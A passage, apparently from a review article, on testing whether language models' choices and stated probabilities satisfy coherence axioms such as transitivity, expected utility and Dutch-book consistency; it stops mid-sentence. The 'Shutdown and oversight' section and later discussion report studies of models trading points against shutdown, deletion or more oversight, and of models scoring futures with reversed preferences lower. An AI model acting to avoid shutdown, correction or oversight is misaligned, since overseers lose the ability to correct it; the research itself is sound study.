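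A model would produce exactly the rates in the third row if it used the ranking A, B, C for 60 percent of its answers, C, A, B for 20 percent and B, C, A for 20 percent. Each of these rankings is consistent. Independent normal noise cannot produce these rates, whatever its variances, because A would then have to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent.

No set of rankings produces the fourth row. If A is above B in 90 percent of the draws and B is above C in 90 percent, then both hold in at least 80 percent, so A must be above C in at least 80 percent. A model could produce these rates by comparing different pairs on different standards, for example A with C on price and the other pairs on quality.

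The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so a test that rejects strong stochastic transitivity doesn't by itself contradict the model.

### Testing for one score with the same noise

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the stricter model, in which every option has the same noise. It covers seven open language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers, namely which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Each language model compared every pair of items in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, with random letters as labels.

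The test first ranks the items by how often each one wins on average, known as its Borda count. For each triple in that order, it measures how far the choice rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, and then averages over the set T of all triples:

D = (1/|T|) × Σ max( max(p_AB, p_BC) − p_AC, 0 )

The triple with rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 contributes 0.3 to the shortfall. The null model assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their Borda counts and never falls as the gap grows. The test fits the best-fitting curve of this kind to the data, simulates 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compares the observed shortfall with the simulated ones.

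The test rejected the null model for nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling answers to differently worded prompts might create such patterns artificially, so the paper also tested each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately. The violations persisted in all eight, with p-values of 0.05 or less, and most of the p-values were the smallest that 1,000 simulations allow.

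The size of the violations varied widely. The median excess over the simulated shortfall across the eight conditions was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The Qwen figure is an average shortfall of 0.02 percentage points, which is within any sensible tolerance. It may also be an artifact of the null model, which replaces hidden scores with Borda counts, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

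Violations on the factual tasks show that cycles needn't come from conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as one of the three largest cities on the list and sometimes as one of the smallest. Triples that included Denver broke the rule 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for the average triple.

### Several rankings in one model

The paper's explanation for the violations is that a language model contains several rankings, perhaps because it learned from text by millions of people with incompatible views. Its mixture model gives the probability of choosing item i over item j as

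p = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that use ranking k, and αₖ is the chance that the model then picks either item with equal probability. Otherwise it compares the items' scores in that ranking, θᵢₖ and θⱼₖ, by the Bradley–Terry rule, which is closely related to the Thurstonian formula. The fit allows up to five rankings, and the effective number of rankings is e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

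On held-out pairs, the mixture model predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. But in 9 of the 28 model-task combinations, the effective number of rankings was 1.11 or less, and some of those cases also show large violations (see table).

| Model and task | Excess violation | Effective number of rankings |
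|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 0.0002 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 0.011 | 3.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 0.078 | 4.89 |

The results for Qwen agree with each other, since it has one ranking and almost no violations. The results for Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas and OLMo on half-lives are harder to explain. A single Bradley–Terry ranking satisfies strong stochastic transitivity by construction, so it cannot fully explain choices that violate that rule. An effective number of 1 means only that adding more rankings did not improve the fit.

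The violations in those cases might come from items the model judges less steadily, which would match the second row of the earlier table. They might also come from the model applying different standards to different pairs. The paper says it cannot distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

The high counts are also uncertain. The mixture model doesn't account for the wording of the prompt, and two of the four wordings ask the language model to play a role, such as a professional comedian, so some of the rankings found may be reactions to the instructions. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so DeepSeek's 4.89 is best read as several rankings rather than a precise count.

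*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests more directly whether choices fit a mixture of rankings. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair of seven principles such as loyalty and physical care. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving the 60 sets of choices mentioned earlier. The test reads each choice probability from the first token, so it has no sampling noise. A single ranking, followed at least half the time, fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of any number of rankings fitted 13.

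These results are not strong evidence against the idea of several rankings, because the mixture test allows no tolerance. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, and A over C 95 percent of the time. Its choices strongly favor a single ranking, yet no mixture of rankings gives exactly these rates, because the first two rates require A to beat C at least 98 percent of the time. A model that is nearly certain of most answers can therefore fail the test because it is slightly less certain of one.

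The order of the options had a larger effect. In 26 of the 30 comparisons between the two orders, either the model's ranking changed or its choices started or stopped fitting a ranking. In one of Grok's sets, harm to someone's physical well-being went from the worst violation to the second least bad when the options swapped places.

None of this was visible after the paper averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and orders. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test although none of its 12 separate sets did. Pooling both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, may likewise produce a ranking that the model does not follow under either order.

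### Value ladders

Rankings of a fixed list are also weak evidence of how a model would treat new options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by changing the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and turned each one into a "ladder" of seven versions, with three worse than the original and three better. One example in their instructions varied the quality of a generator from poor to excellent.

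Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and 35 needed revision. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each step was a clear improvement, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed. The tested models compared every version with 30 fixed statements from other topics, ten times in each order at temperature 0. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve.

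Across 16 model configurations, the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3 percent of the time on average, but only 59.5 percent of the seven-point curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1 percent for a GLM-4.5 model with no training after pretraining to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues say that a coherent model should score near 100 percent.

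That benchmark does not allow for mistakes. Suppose a chooser with a perfect ranking should reject the three worst versions in favour of the comparison statement and accept the four best. It answers once for each version, and each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. Its curve passes if all seven answers are right (0.9⁷ = 0.478) or if the wrong answers only move the point at which it switches (another 0.12). In total, it passes 59.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the average for the real models. The models erred 2.7 percent of the time when choosing between versions of the same outcome. At that error rate, the chooser would pass 87 percent of the time.

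One answer per version is a fair approximation, since a model at temperature 0 will usually repeat its answer. The errors are therefore mostly stable reactions to the wording of a particular version rather than random variation. Whether to call them noise or incoherence depends on the claim under test. They matter a great deal if the claim is that the model chooses the better option regardless of wording.

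Results on less strict measures were much better. The best-fitting never-falling curve explained an average of 93 percent of the variation in win rates (R² = 0.932), and 77.2 percent of curves had a statistically significant rising trend. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices from the version's position on the ladder, scoring 91.8 percent on average, where guessing scores 50 percent. Shuffling the positions still gave 66.4 percent because some comparison statements are easier to beat than others.

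The strict measure may be a poor guide to order, as the GLM-4.5 model without further training shows. It had the lowest strict score, but the never-falling curves fitted it better than they fitted most other models (R² = 0.964), and 87.4 percent of its curves had a significant upward trend. Its win rates came from answer probabilities instead of sampled answers, so they varied continuously and any tiny dip counted as a failure. Conversely, a model that rejects all seven versions passes the strict test because its curve is flat.

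The effect of reasoning before answering varied by model. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano rose from 25.3 to 58.2 percent, GPT-5.4 Mini from 54.1 to 74.3 percent, and the full GPT-5.4 from 41.3 to 58.6 percent. Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by only 4 points, and GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

With reasoning on, fewer of the GPT-5.4 models' curves had a significant upward trend (76.8 percent for Nano, down from 86.1). Part of the gain may therefore come from flatter curves, where a model gives the same answer to every version. But reasoning also made Nano's held-out choices 8.9 points more predictable, so flatter curves probably don't explain all of the gain.

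Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the failures because it would affect all topics equally. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 percent on ladders about life and species but 38 percent on personal freedom. But noise disrupts choices more when options are close in value, so it need not affect topics equally. The samples are also small, with four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

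### Portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes each option as a financial portfolio with two numbers, its expected return and its risk, which avoids most wording problems. It tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning. Most of its measures average over the two orders of the options, and each runs from 0 to 1.

All 12 models scored 1.000 on choosing a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for four models. The transitivity score covers only triples in which the first two choices imply a third, so choosing at random would score 0.5.

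The models also did badly on two other tests. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so a model with no bias towards either letter would choose each half the time and score 1. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 because they nearly always chose the same letter. The paper points out that this bias is harmless here, since either answer gives the same result.

The other test adds a third portfolio that is worse than the first two. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change of about 17 percent. The value of an option, or at least the strength of the preference for it, therefore depends on what else is available.

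### Shutdown and oversight

The shutdown theorems assume that the AI system itself has preferences over outcomes. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points. The prompt stated that the goal was to maximise points, and that choosing 3 would bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. Another version offered free time as a reward for choosing 2. They collected 50 answers at each intensity for every model and category.

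In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category, the choice of the points-maximising option changed significantly with intensity. Only 5 combinations met the study's standard for a coherent trade-off, which required a large change and a steady or sharp transition, and 26 showed no trade-off. The results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the extra point for almost any risk of shutdown (estimated switching point 0.49), but under oversight it kept choosing the extra point up to an intensity of about 8. Claude Opus 4.1 switched only for deletion, not shutdown, and did so as soon as the intensity rose above zero.

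The 26 cases without a trade-off are not evidence of incoherence, because a model that always takes 3 points is following its instructions, and its choices fit a preference ordering that ranks points first. Mikaelson and colleagues observed that the Claude models strongly resisted departing from the option that achieved the goal.

Their standard for coherence also allowed no dips, and they did not compare the results with a null model. If a model's true rate is 50 percent at two neighbouring intensities, 50 answers at each will show a drop 46 percent of the time and a rise just as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the 3 points to never taking them as the threat of shutdown grew. They still labelled it a "weak trade-off" because its transition was not steady enough. The 5 in 48 therefore probably underestimates how often models make consistent trade-offs.

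### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

GPT-4o's choices between portfolios were perfectly transitive, but adding a worse portfolio changed its odds of choosing one of the other two over the other enough to score 0.301. In the points game, its transitions were unstable in five of six categories. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.968 on transitivity with portfolios, but it violated strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas and seemed to have about three rankings of jokes.

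Tests of whether a model's choices fit one preference ordering give different results mainly because some look only at which option usually wins, while others look at how often it wins. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* concludes that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability shows up in choices only when the model is close to indifferent. A small change in the prompt can move a choice rate from 95 to 75 percent without changing the winner, so it does not affect the number of preference cycles. The same change can reverse a preference of 55 percent. Tests with many near-ties, such as comparisons of jokes, will therefore show more violations than tests that include options as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

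The tests also differ in how many errors a chooser can make and still pass. One bad triple out of 35 fails a set of seven moral principles, and one dip fails a ladder, but one cycle barely changes an average over many triples. To put the headline figures on the same scale, the table gives the error rate at which a chooser with a perfect ranking and independent errors would get the same result.

| Test | Result | Coin flips would give | Equivalent error rate |
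|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues: cycles among three outcomes | Under 1% of triples, largest models | 25% | About 1% |
| *Do large language models rank moral values?*: seven principles fit one ranking | 60% of sets | 0.2% | About 3% |
| Ajayi and colleagues: seven win rates never fall | 59.5% of curves | 6% | 8–10% |

All three results are far from what coin flips would give, and they correspond to error rates between about 1 and 10 percent. They are closer than they sound, since "under 1 percent" could be read as near-perfect coherence and "59.5 percent" as failure almost half the time. The models and questions differ, so the remaining gap does not reflect the tests alone.

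Real errors are not independent, though, so the equivalent rates make the models look more consistent than they are. Grok nearly reversed its ranking when the options swapped places, which changed many answers at once. A model whose ranking depends on the order of the options can still have a low error rate within each order, so a tester who uses only one order will miss the inconsistency.

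## Testing expected utility and whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A ranking gives the order of a model's preferences but not their strength. If a model prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to nothing, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit its choices, and so do 100, 1 and 0. Under the first set, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is as good as a sure $50, but under the second it is far better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between gambles, so a tester has to check whether the model values a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Theorems about shutdown also assume that the utility function governs what the model does, and answers to "A or B" questions can't show whether it does.

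### Independence, and how noise can imitate a violation

A version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, tests the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one never changes the preference between them. It offers two choices:

- A, $3,000 for certain, or B, an 80 percent chance of $4,000.
- C, a 25 percent chance of $3,000, or D, a 20 percent chance of $4,000.

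Suppose A is a certain $3,000 and B is an 80 percent chance of $4,000. C is a 25 percent chance of winning A, and D is a 25 percent chance of winning B, which amounts to a 20 percent chance of $4,000. An agent that maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Many people choose A over B but D over C. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that u($3,000) is more than 0.8 × u($4,000) and the second means that it is less, so no utility function fits both.

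If a trained model picks A over B 80 percent of the time, how often it should pick C over D depends on the source of the noise in its choices. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) reviews several noise models. In one, the agent adds random errors to fixed expected utilities. The expected utility gap between C and D is a quarter of the gap between A and B, so the same errors blur it more, and with logistic errors the rate falls to 59 percent. In another, the agent draws a new utility function for each answer. Every such function ranks the two pairs the same way, so the rate stays at 80 percent. A drop to 59 percent therefore matches the first noise model's prediction but violates the second's, while a drop to 40 percent would refute both.

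Describing outcomes more fully can also remove the paradox. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the usual human choices satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the agent would have received from the option it turned down. Winning nothing after refusing a certain $3,000 is then worse than winning nothing otherwise. The tester has to decide beforehand whether outcomes can include this information.

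### Fitted scores for gambles

Mazeika and colleagues extended their forced-choice procedure to gambles and fitted a score to each one. They compared this score with the probability-weighted average of the scores of the gamble's outcomes. Some gambles stated their probabilities, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. Others left the probabilities implicit. For example, "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should score about the same as the average over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is.

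For both kinds of gamble, the average error shrank as models got larger. For implicit gambles, the error had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This trend covers models from 2024 and earlier, and it doesn't show that any of them satisfies the premise closely enough for a theorem to apply.

The size of the error is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the outcomes. A sensible model will score a gamble between its best and worst outcomes, so if a 50–50 gamble has outcomes 0.4 apart, the error can't exceed 0.2 however badly the model averages. An error of 0.2 is a good result if the outcomes are 4 apart.

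The scale is also a problem. In a random utility model, the distance between two outcomes' scores comes from how often the trained model picks one outcome over the other, so the scale depends on how noisy its answers are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes from choices between gambles. The comparison tests whether the two scales agree, and a trained model could satisfy all four axioms but fail this test because its answers are noisier for some kinds of outcome than for others.

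Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that lead to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the scores of the starting states came closer to those implied by the endings and their probabilities. As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The fit stayed poor, so the closer match wasn't an artefact of a flexible fitting method.

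They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted score more than 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but this test also lacks a null model, which matters because even a perfect maximiser will often name the painting with the lower fitted score if two are nearly tied at the top. The test shows that the scores predict answers outside the A-or-B format, though naming a painting is still an answer to a question about preferences.

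### Axiom tests with and without reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning reduces violations of the four axioms across model families and sizes. They concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

They then looked at how the reasoning model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble. Its choices switched sharply where the gamble's expected payoff equalled the sure amount, and its utility for money was nearly linear. By contrast, all 12 models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which answered without reasoning, were risk-averse. Risk aversion is compatible with expected utility, since it only requires each extra dollar to add less utility than the last.

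A model that writes out the expected payoff of each option and picks the larger number will automatically satisfy independence, at least for gambles over money. This is little evidence of how it would treat outcomes with no number attached, such as being shut down, because it has to value them before it can average anything. These questions can also be strange for a model. In one sample of reasoning, the larger Qwen3-8B was offered $20 or $30 and went back and forth over whether to answer "Indifferent", since an AI can't receive money, before choosing $30.

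However, Qwen3-4B named lower prices when selling an object than when buying it, so a trader could buy from the model and sell back to it at a profit. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoff, although its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly coherent under each of two prompts but have a different utility function under each. A theorem about an agent with one utility function would apply to the model only under a fixed prompt, if at all.

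### Measuring how far choices are from any utility function

Economists can check, without fitting scores, whether any utility function could explain what someone buys at different prices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a sensible utility function can explain the purchases exactly when they don't contain a certain kind of contradiction. Andrews recommends this theorem, among others, for testing AI systems.

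Suppose a model has $20 to spend on two goods. In the first round, X costs $2 and Y costs $1, and it buys 8 X and 4 Y. In the second round the prices swap, and it buys 6 X and 7 Y. The second bundle would have cost $19 at the first round's prices, and the first bundle would have cost $16 at the second round's prices, so in each round the model could have afforded the bundle it didn't choose. If the model prefers more to less, its choices imply that each bundle is better than the other, which is impossible.

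Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction e such that scaling every budget by e removes these contradictions. Here the second bundle costs 95 percent of the first budget, and the first bundle costs 80 percent of the second budget. The contradiction needs both comparisons, so it disappears once e drops below 0.95, which makes the index 0.95. The choices look like those of a consistent buyer who wastes up to 5 percent of the budget.

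The efficiency index can understate the problem. A trader could buy the first bundle for $16 at the second round's prices and sell it to the model for $20 in the first round. Buying the second bundle at the first round's prices and selling it to the model in the second round would gain another $1. The total gain is $5 of the $40 the model spent, so a rival measure, the money pump index, would be 12.5 percent. Andrews also points out that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when the choices contradict each other, if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random avoids this.

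Two budgets make a weak test. In this example, only a third of each budget line lies within the other budget, so a buyer who picks a random point on each line will contradict itself only one time in nine. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found an average index above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Andrews considers their tests powerful enough for their purpose but notes that they used two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects richer settings to be more demanding.

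Passing Afriat's test shows that some utility function fits the model's choices, but that function needn't value gambles by expected utility. Suppose X now pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and Y pays $1 if it stays dry. In the first round, X costs $2 and Y costs $1, and the model again spends $20 on 8 X and 4 Y. In the second, the prices are swapped, and the model spends $40 on 12 X and 14 Y. Afriat's test finds no contradiction, because the second bundle would have cost $38 in the first round, more than the model had. But a risk-averse agent that maximizes expected utility holds more of the ticket that costs twice as much only if it thinks that ticket is at least twice as likely to pay. The first round therefore implies that the model thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies that it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

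The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition that rules out all contradictions of this second kind. Andrews turns it into an index that equals 1 when a single set of beliefs and a concave utility function explain every choice. As of August 2026, he knew of no study that had applied such a test to language models.

### Inferring costs from decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated models' utility functions from decisions with consequences. They gave four models short clinical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a disease. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They found the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

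Suppose a model assigns a disease a probability of 20 percent, and assigns costs of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a missed case and 0.5 to deferring. The expected cost is 0.8 for diagnosing the disease, 2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. The consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the model took the action its costs and probabilities implied.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
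|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of how bad each kind of error was were poor guides to their decisions, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. Asking a model for its utility function is therefore not enough to determine it.

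The fitted costs did better partly because the researchers chose them to match the decisions they were then scored on. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A deferral cost near zero predicts that perfectly, so a high score in those settings is little evidence of how the model weighs false alarms against missed cases.

A harder test is whether the fitted costs predict how much a change to the prompt helps. When the prompt specified new costs, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When the prompt supplied the correct probability, the correlation was −0.26, because the models also began to act as if deferring had a higher cost. Expected utility theory treats beliefs and preferences as separate, but here changing the models' beliefs also changed the preferences implied by their choices.

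The method depends on the model stating the probability it actually uses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks this by testing whether the decision still helps to predict who is ill once the stated probability is known. If it does, the model used information that its stated probability left out. Passing this test doesn't prove that the model uses its stated probability, since some agents that distort probabilities also pass.

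Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, stated the costs of errors so that they did not have to be inferred. If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever it estimates the chance of dropping out to be above 100/1,100, or 9.1 percent. Six small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, often acted against their own stated probabilities, and those probabilities changed when only the costs changed.

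Some of that movement is sampling noise, so the researchers calculated how much to expect from a model with stable beliefs. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reference belief is the average of five, a new answer differs from the reference by about 0.087 on average, even when the belief hasn't changed. Training the models to keep their original estimate and pick the cheaper action made them substantially more coherent, including in subject areas outside the training data. The result of an expected utility check therefore applies only to the version of the model tested, since further training can change it.

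### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether elicited preferences motivate behaviour. They fitted a preference ranking for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in each of four domains. Three domains concerned whose lives to save, with the options differing by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the worst of the 28 scored 0.889. By the standards of most preference tests, these models had coherent preferences.

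The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who saw neither the funding offer nor the condition, compared the two pieces in both orders and decided by majority. They judged 8,400 pairs.

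The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. On its own, this result could mean that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, that the tasks left no room for improvement, or that the models ignored everything in the prompt except the task. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same procedure with other changes to the prompt.

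| Change to the prompt | Win rate for the changed version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred instead of dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Added plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The plea for effort is the positive control. It produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect improvement and the models had room to improve. The null result is consistent with the preferred outcome raising the win rate by at most about 3.6 points above chance, less than a seventh of the plea's effect. A tester could conclude that the preferred outcome's effect was negligible if the tolerance set in advance was 5 points, but not if it was 3.

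Other checks supported this result. The gap between two outcomes' scores didn't predict which piece won, and letting the models reason before writing the essay made no difference. Measured features of the writing also fit the judges' verdicts. The plea made incident reports about 66 words longer on average and their action items more concrete, while the preferred outcome had no reliable effect on any measured feature.

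One objection is that a utility maximiser needn't work harder for a better prize, because if effort has no downside, it should do its best for any outcome it prefers to none. But a plea for effort improved the writing, so the models were not already doing their best. A stronger objection is that the models may give almost no weight to a promise from an imaginary sponsor, and a maximiser would then be right to ignore it. The models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, which suggests that they do respond to promised consequences, but training to avoid harmful requests could cause the same drop without any weighing of outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences elicited this way are not incentives. The evidence supports that conclusion for writing quality and hypothetical prizes, but the models tested did not include the strongest available.

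### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a stronger link for some kinds of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models over 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two entities the user should give to. The advice closely followed the preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when asked about entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

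Stated preferences were only weakly linked to performance. The researchers asked models yes-or-no reading questions and told them that a correct answer would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did better for entities they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the clearest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. The researchers found no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, including security challenges, but they compared only ten entities per model and say the comparison was too small to detect small effects.

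Choosing which charity to recommend is similar to answering the question that produced the ranking, and the prompt acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences. Answering a reading question correctly is a different kind of task. Together with Zhou and Ackerman's results, this suggests that elicited preferences affect choices between named options much more than they affect how well a model performs.

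### Which theorems survive without motivation

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns choices, so it can apply to a model that doesn't work harder for outcomes it prefers. If the model's choices between gambles satisfied the axioms closely enough, its utility function would predict its answers to further questions of the same kind. That matters wherever people let a model recommend or select options, such as donations. The money-pump argument also still applies, since a model that accepts trades by saying which contract it prefers can lose money even if the prize doesn't affect how hard it works.

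Turner and colleagues' theorem assumes a reward function, and Krakovna and Kramar's assumes a learned goal. A ranking taken from forced choices can't substitute for either unless the model acts on it. For example, a model might rank its own shutdown last yet do nothing to prevent it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, but noted that this didn't show that today's models resist such changes.

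The shutdown theorems may still apply to a model whose elicited preferences don't motivate it. The model may pursue a goal that it got from its instructions or training and that questions about charities and lives saved don't cover. To find out, a tester has to measure how the model behaves when it acts, including whether it drifts from an assigned goal over a long task.

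## Testing whether stated probabilities are coherent

Expected utility is a probability-weighted average, so any theorem about it assumes that the agent's beliefs form a single probability distribution. Each event must have a probability from 0 to 1, the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 1, and the probability of a broader event must be the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes it covers. Statisticians call such beliefs coherent, which is a different property from having coherent preferences.

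Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. It should then accept 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one ticket pays, so the model loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the model instead, and the model would again lose 0.1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

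De Finetti proved that a Dutch book is impossible exactly when some probability distribution agrees with all the stated numbers, which is what coherence means for the events in the test. Andrews advises keeping the model in one role throughout the test, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that the same model in two roles should give the same probabilities. Coherence is a separate question from whether the model acts on its numbers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that a decision-maker can act faithfully on beliefs that break the rules of probability.

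### Separate conversations and a single one

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

- Normalisation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- Monotonicity: an event is never more probable than another event that it implies. Each scenario had six thresholds, such as the share of a region that an army will control.
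- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

When each question was asked in a new conversation, all three models broke the rules often, in more than 50 percent of scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88 percent chance that it would not. It also gave Russia an 80 percent chance of controlling at least 75 percent of Donbass, but only a 60 percent chance of controlling at least 70 percent.

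The violation rates are harder to interpret than these examples, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and did not compare the results with a null model. Suppose a model has perfectly coherent beliefs, but its answer comes out 5 points too high in a fifth of conversations and 5 points too low in another fifth. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite then add up to 100 percent only if both answers are right or the two errors cancel. That happens 44 percent of the time (0.6² + 2 × 0.2²), so the model would break the normalisation rule in 56 percent of scenarios. Noise of that size can't explain the Taiwan answers, which add up to 123 percent, but could explain many smaller violations. One of the extensionality scenarios is also doubtful, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

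Asking all the related questions in one conversation reduced violations for all three models. Gemini's rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios, though that result is compatible with a true rate of about 15 percent. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep one set of beliefs across conversations. The single-conversation test is easier, though, because the earlier answers are still in the context. A model that has just answered 35 percent only needs to subtract from 100 to make its next answer consistent.

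### How large the violations are

A yes-or-no count treats 100.1 percent and 123 percent alike, so a tester also needs a measure of size. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the profit that a trader could guarantee by correcting the model's probabilities in a simulated market. For an event and its opposite with stated probabilities p and q, the profit is

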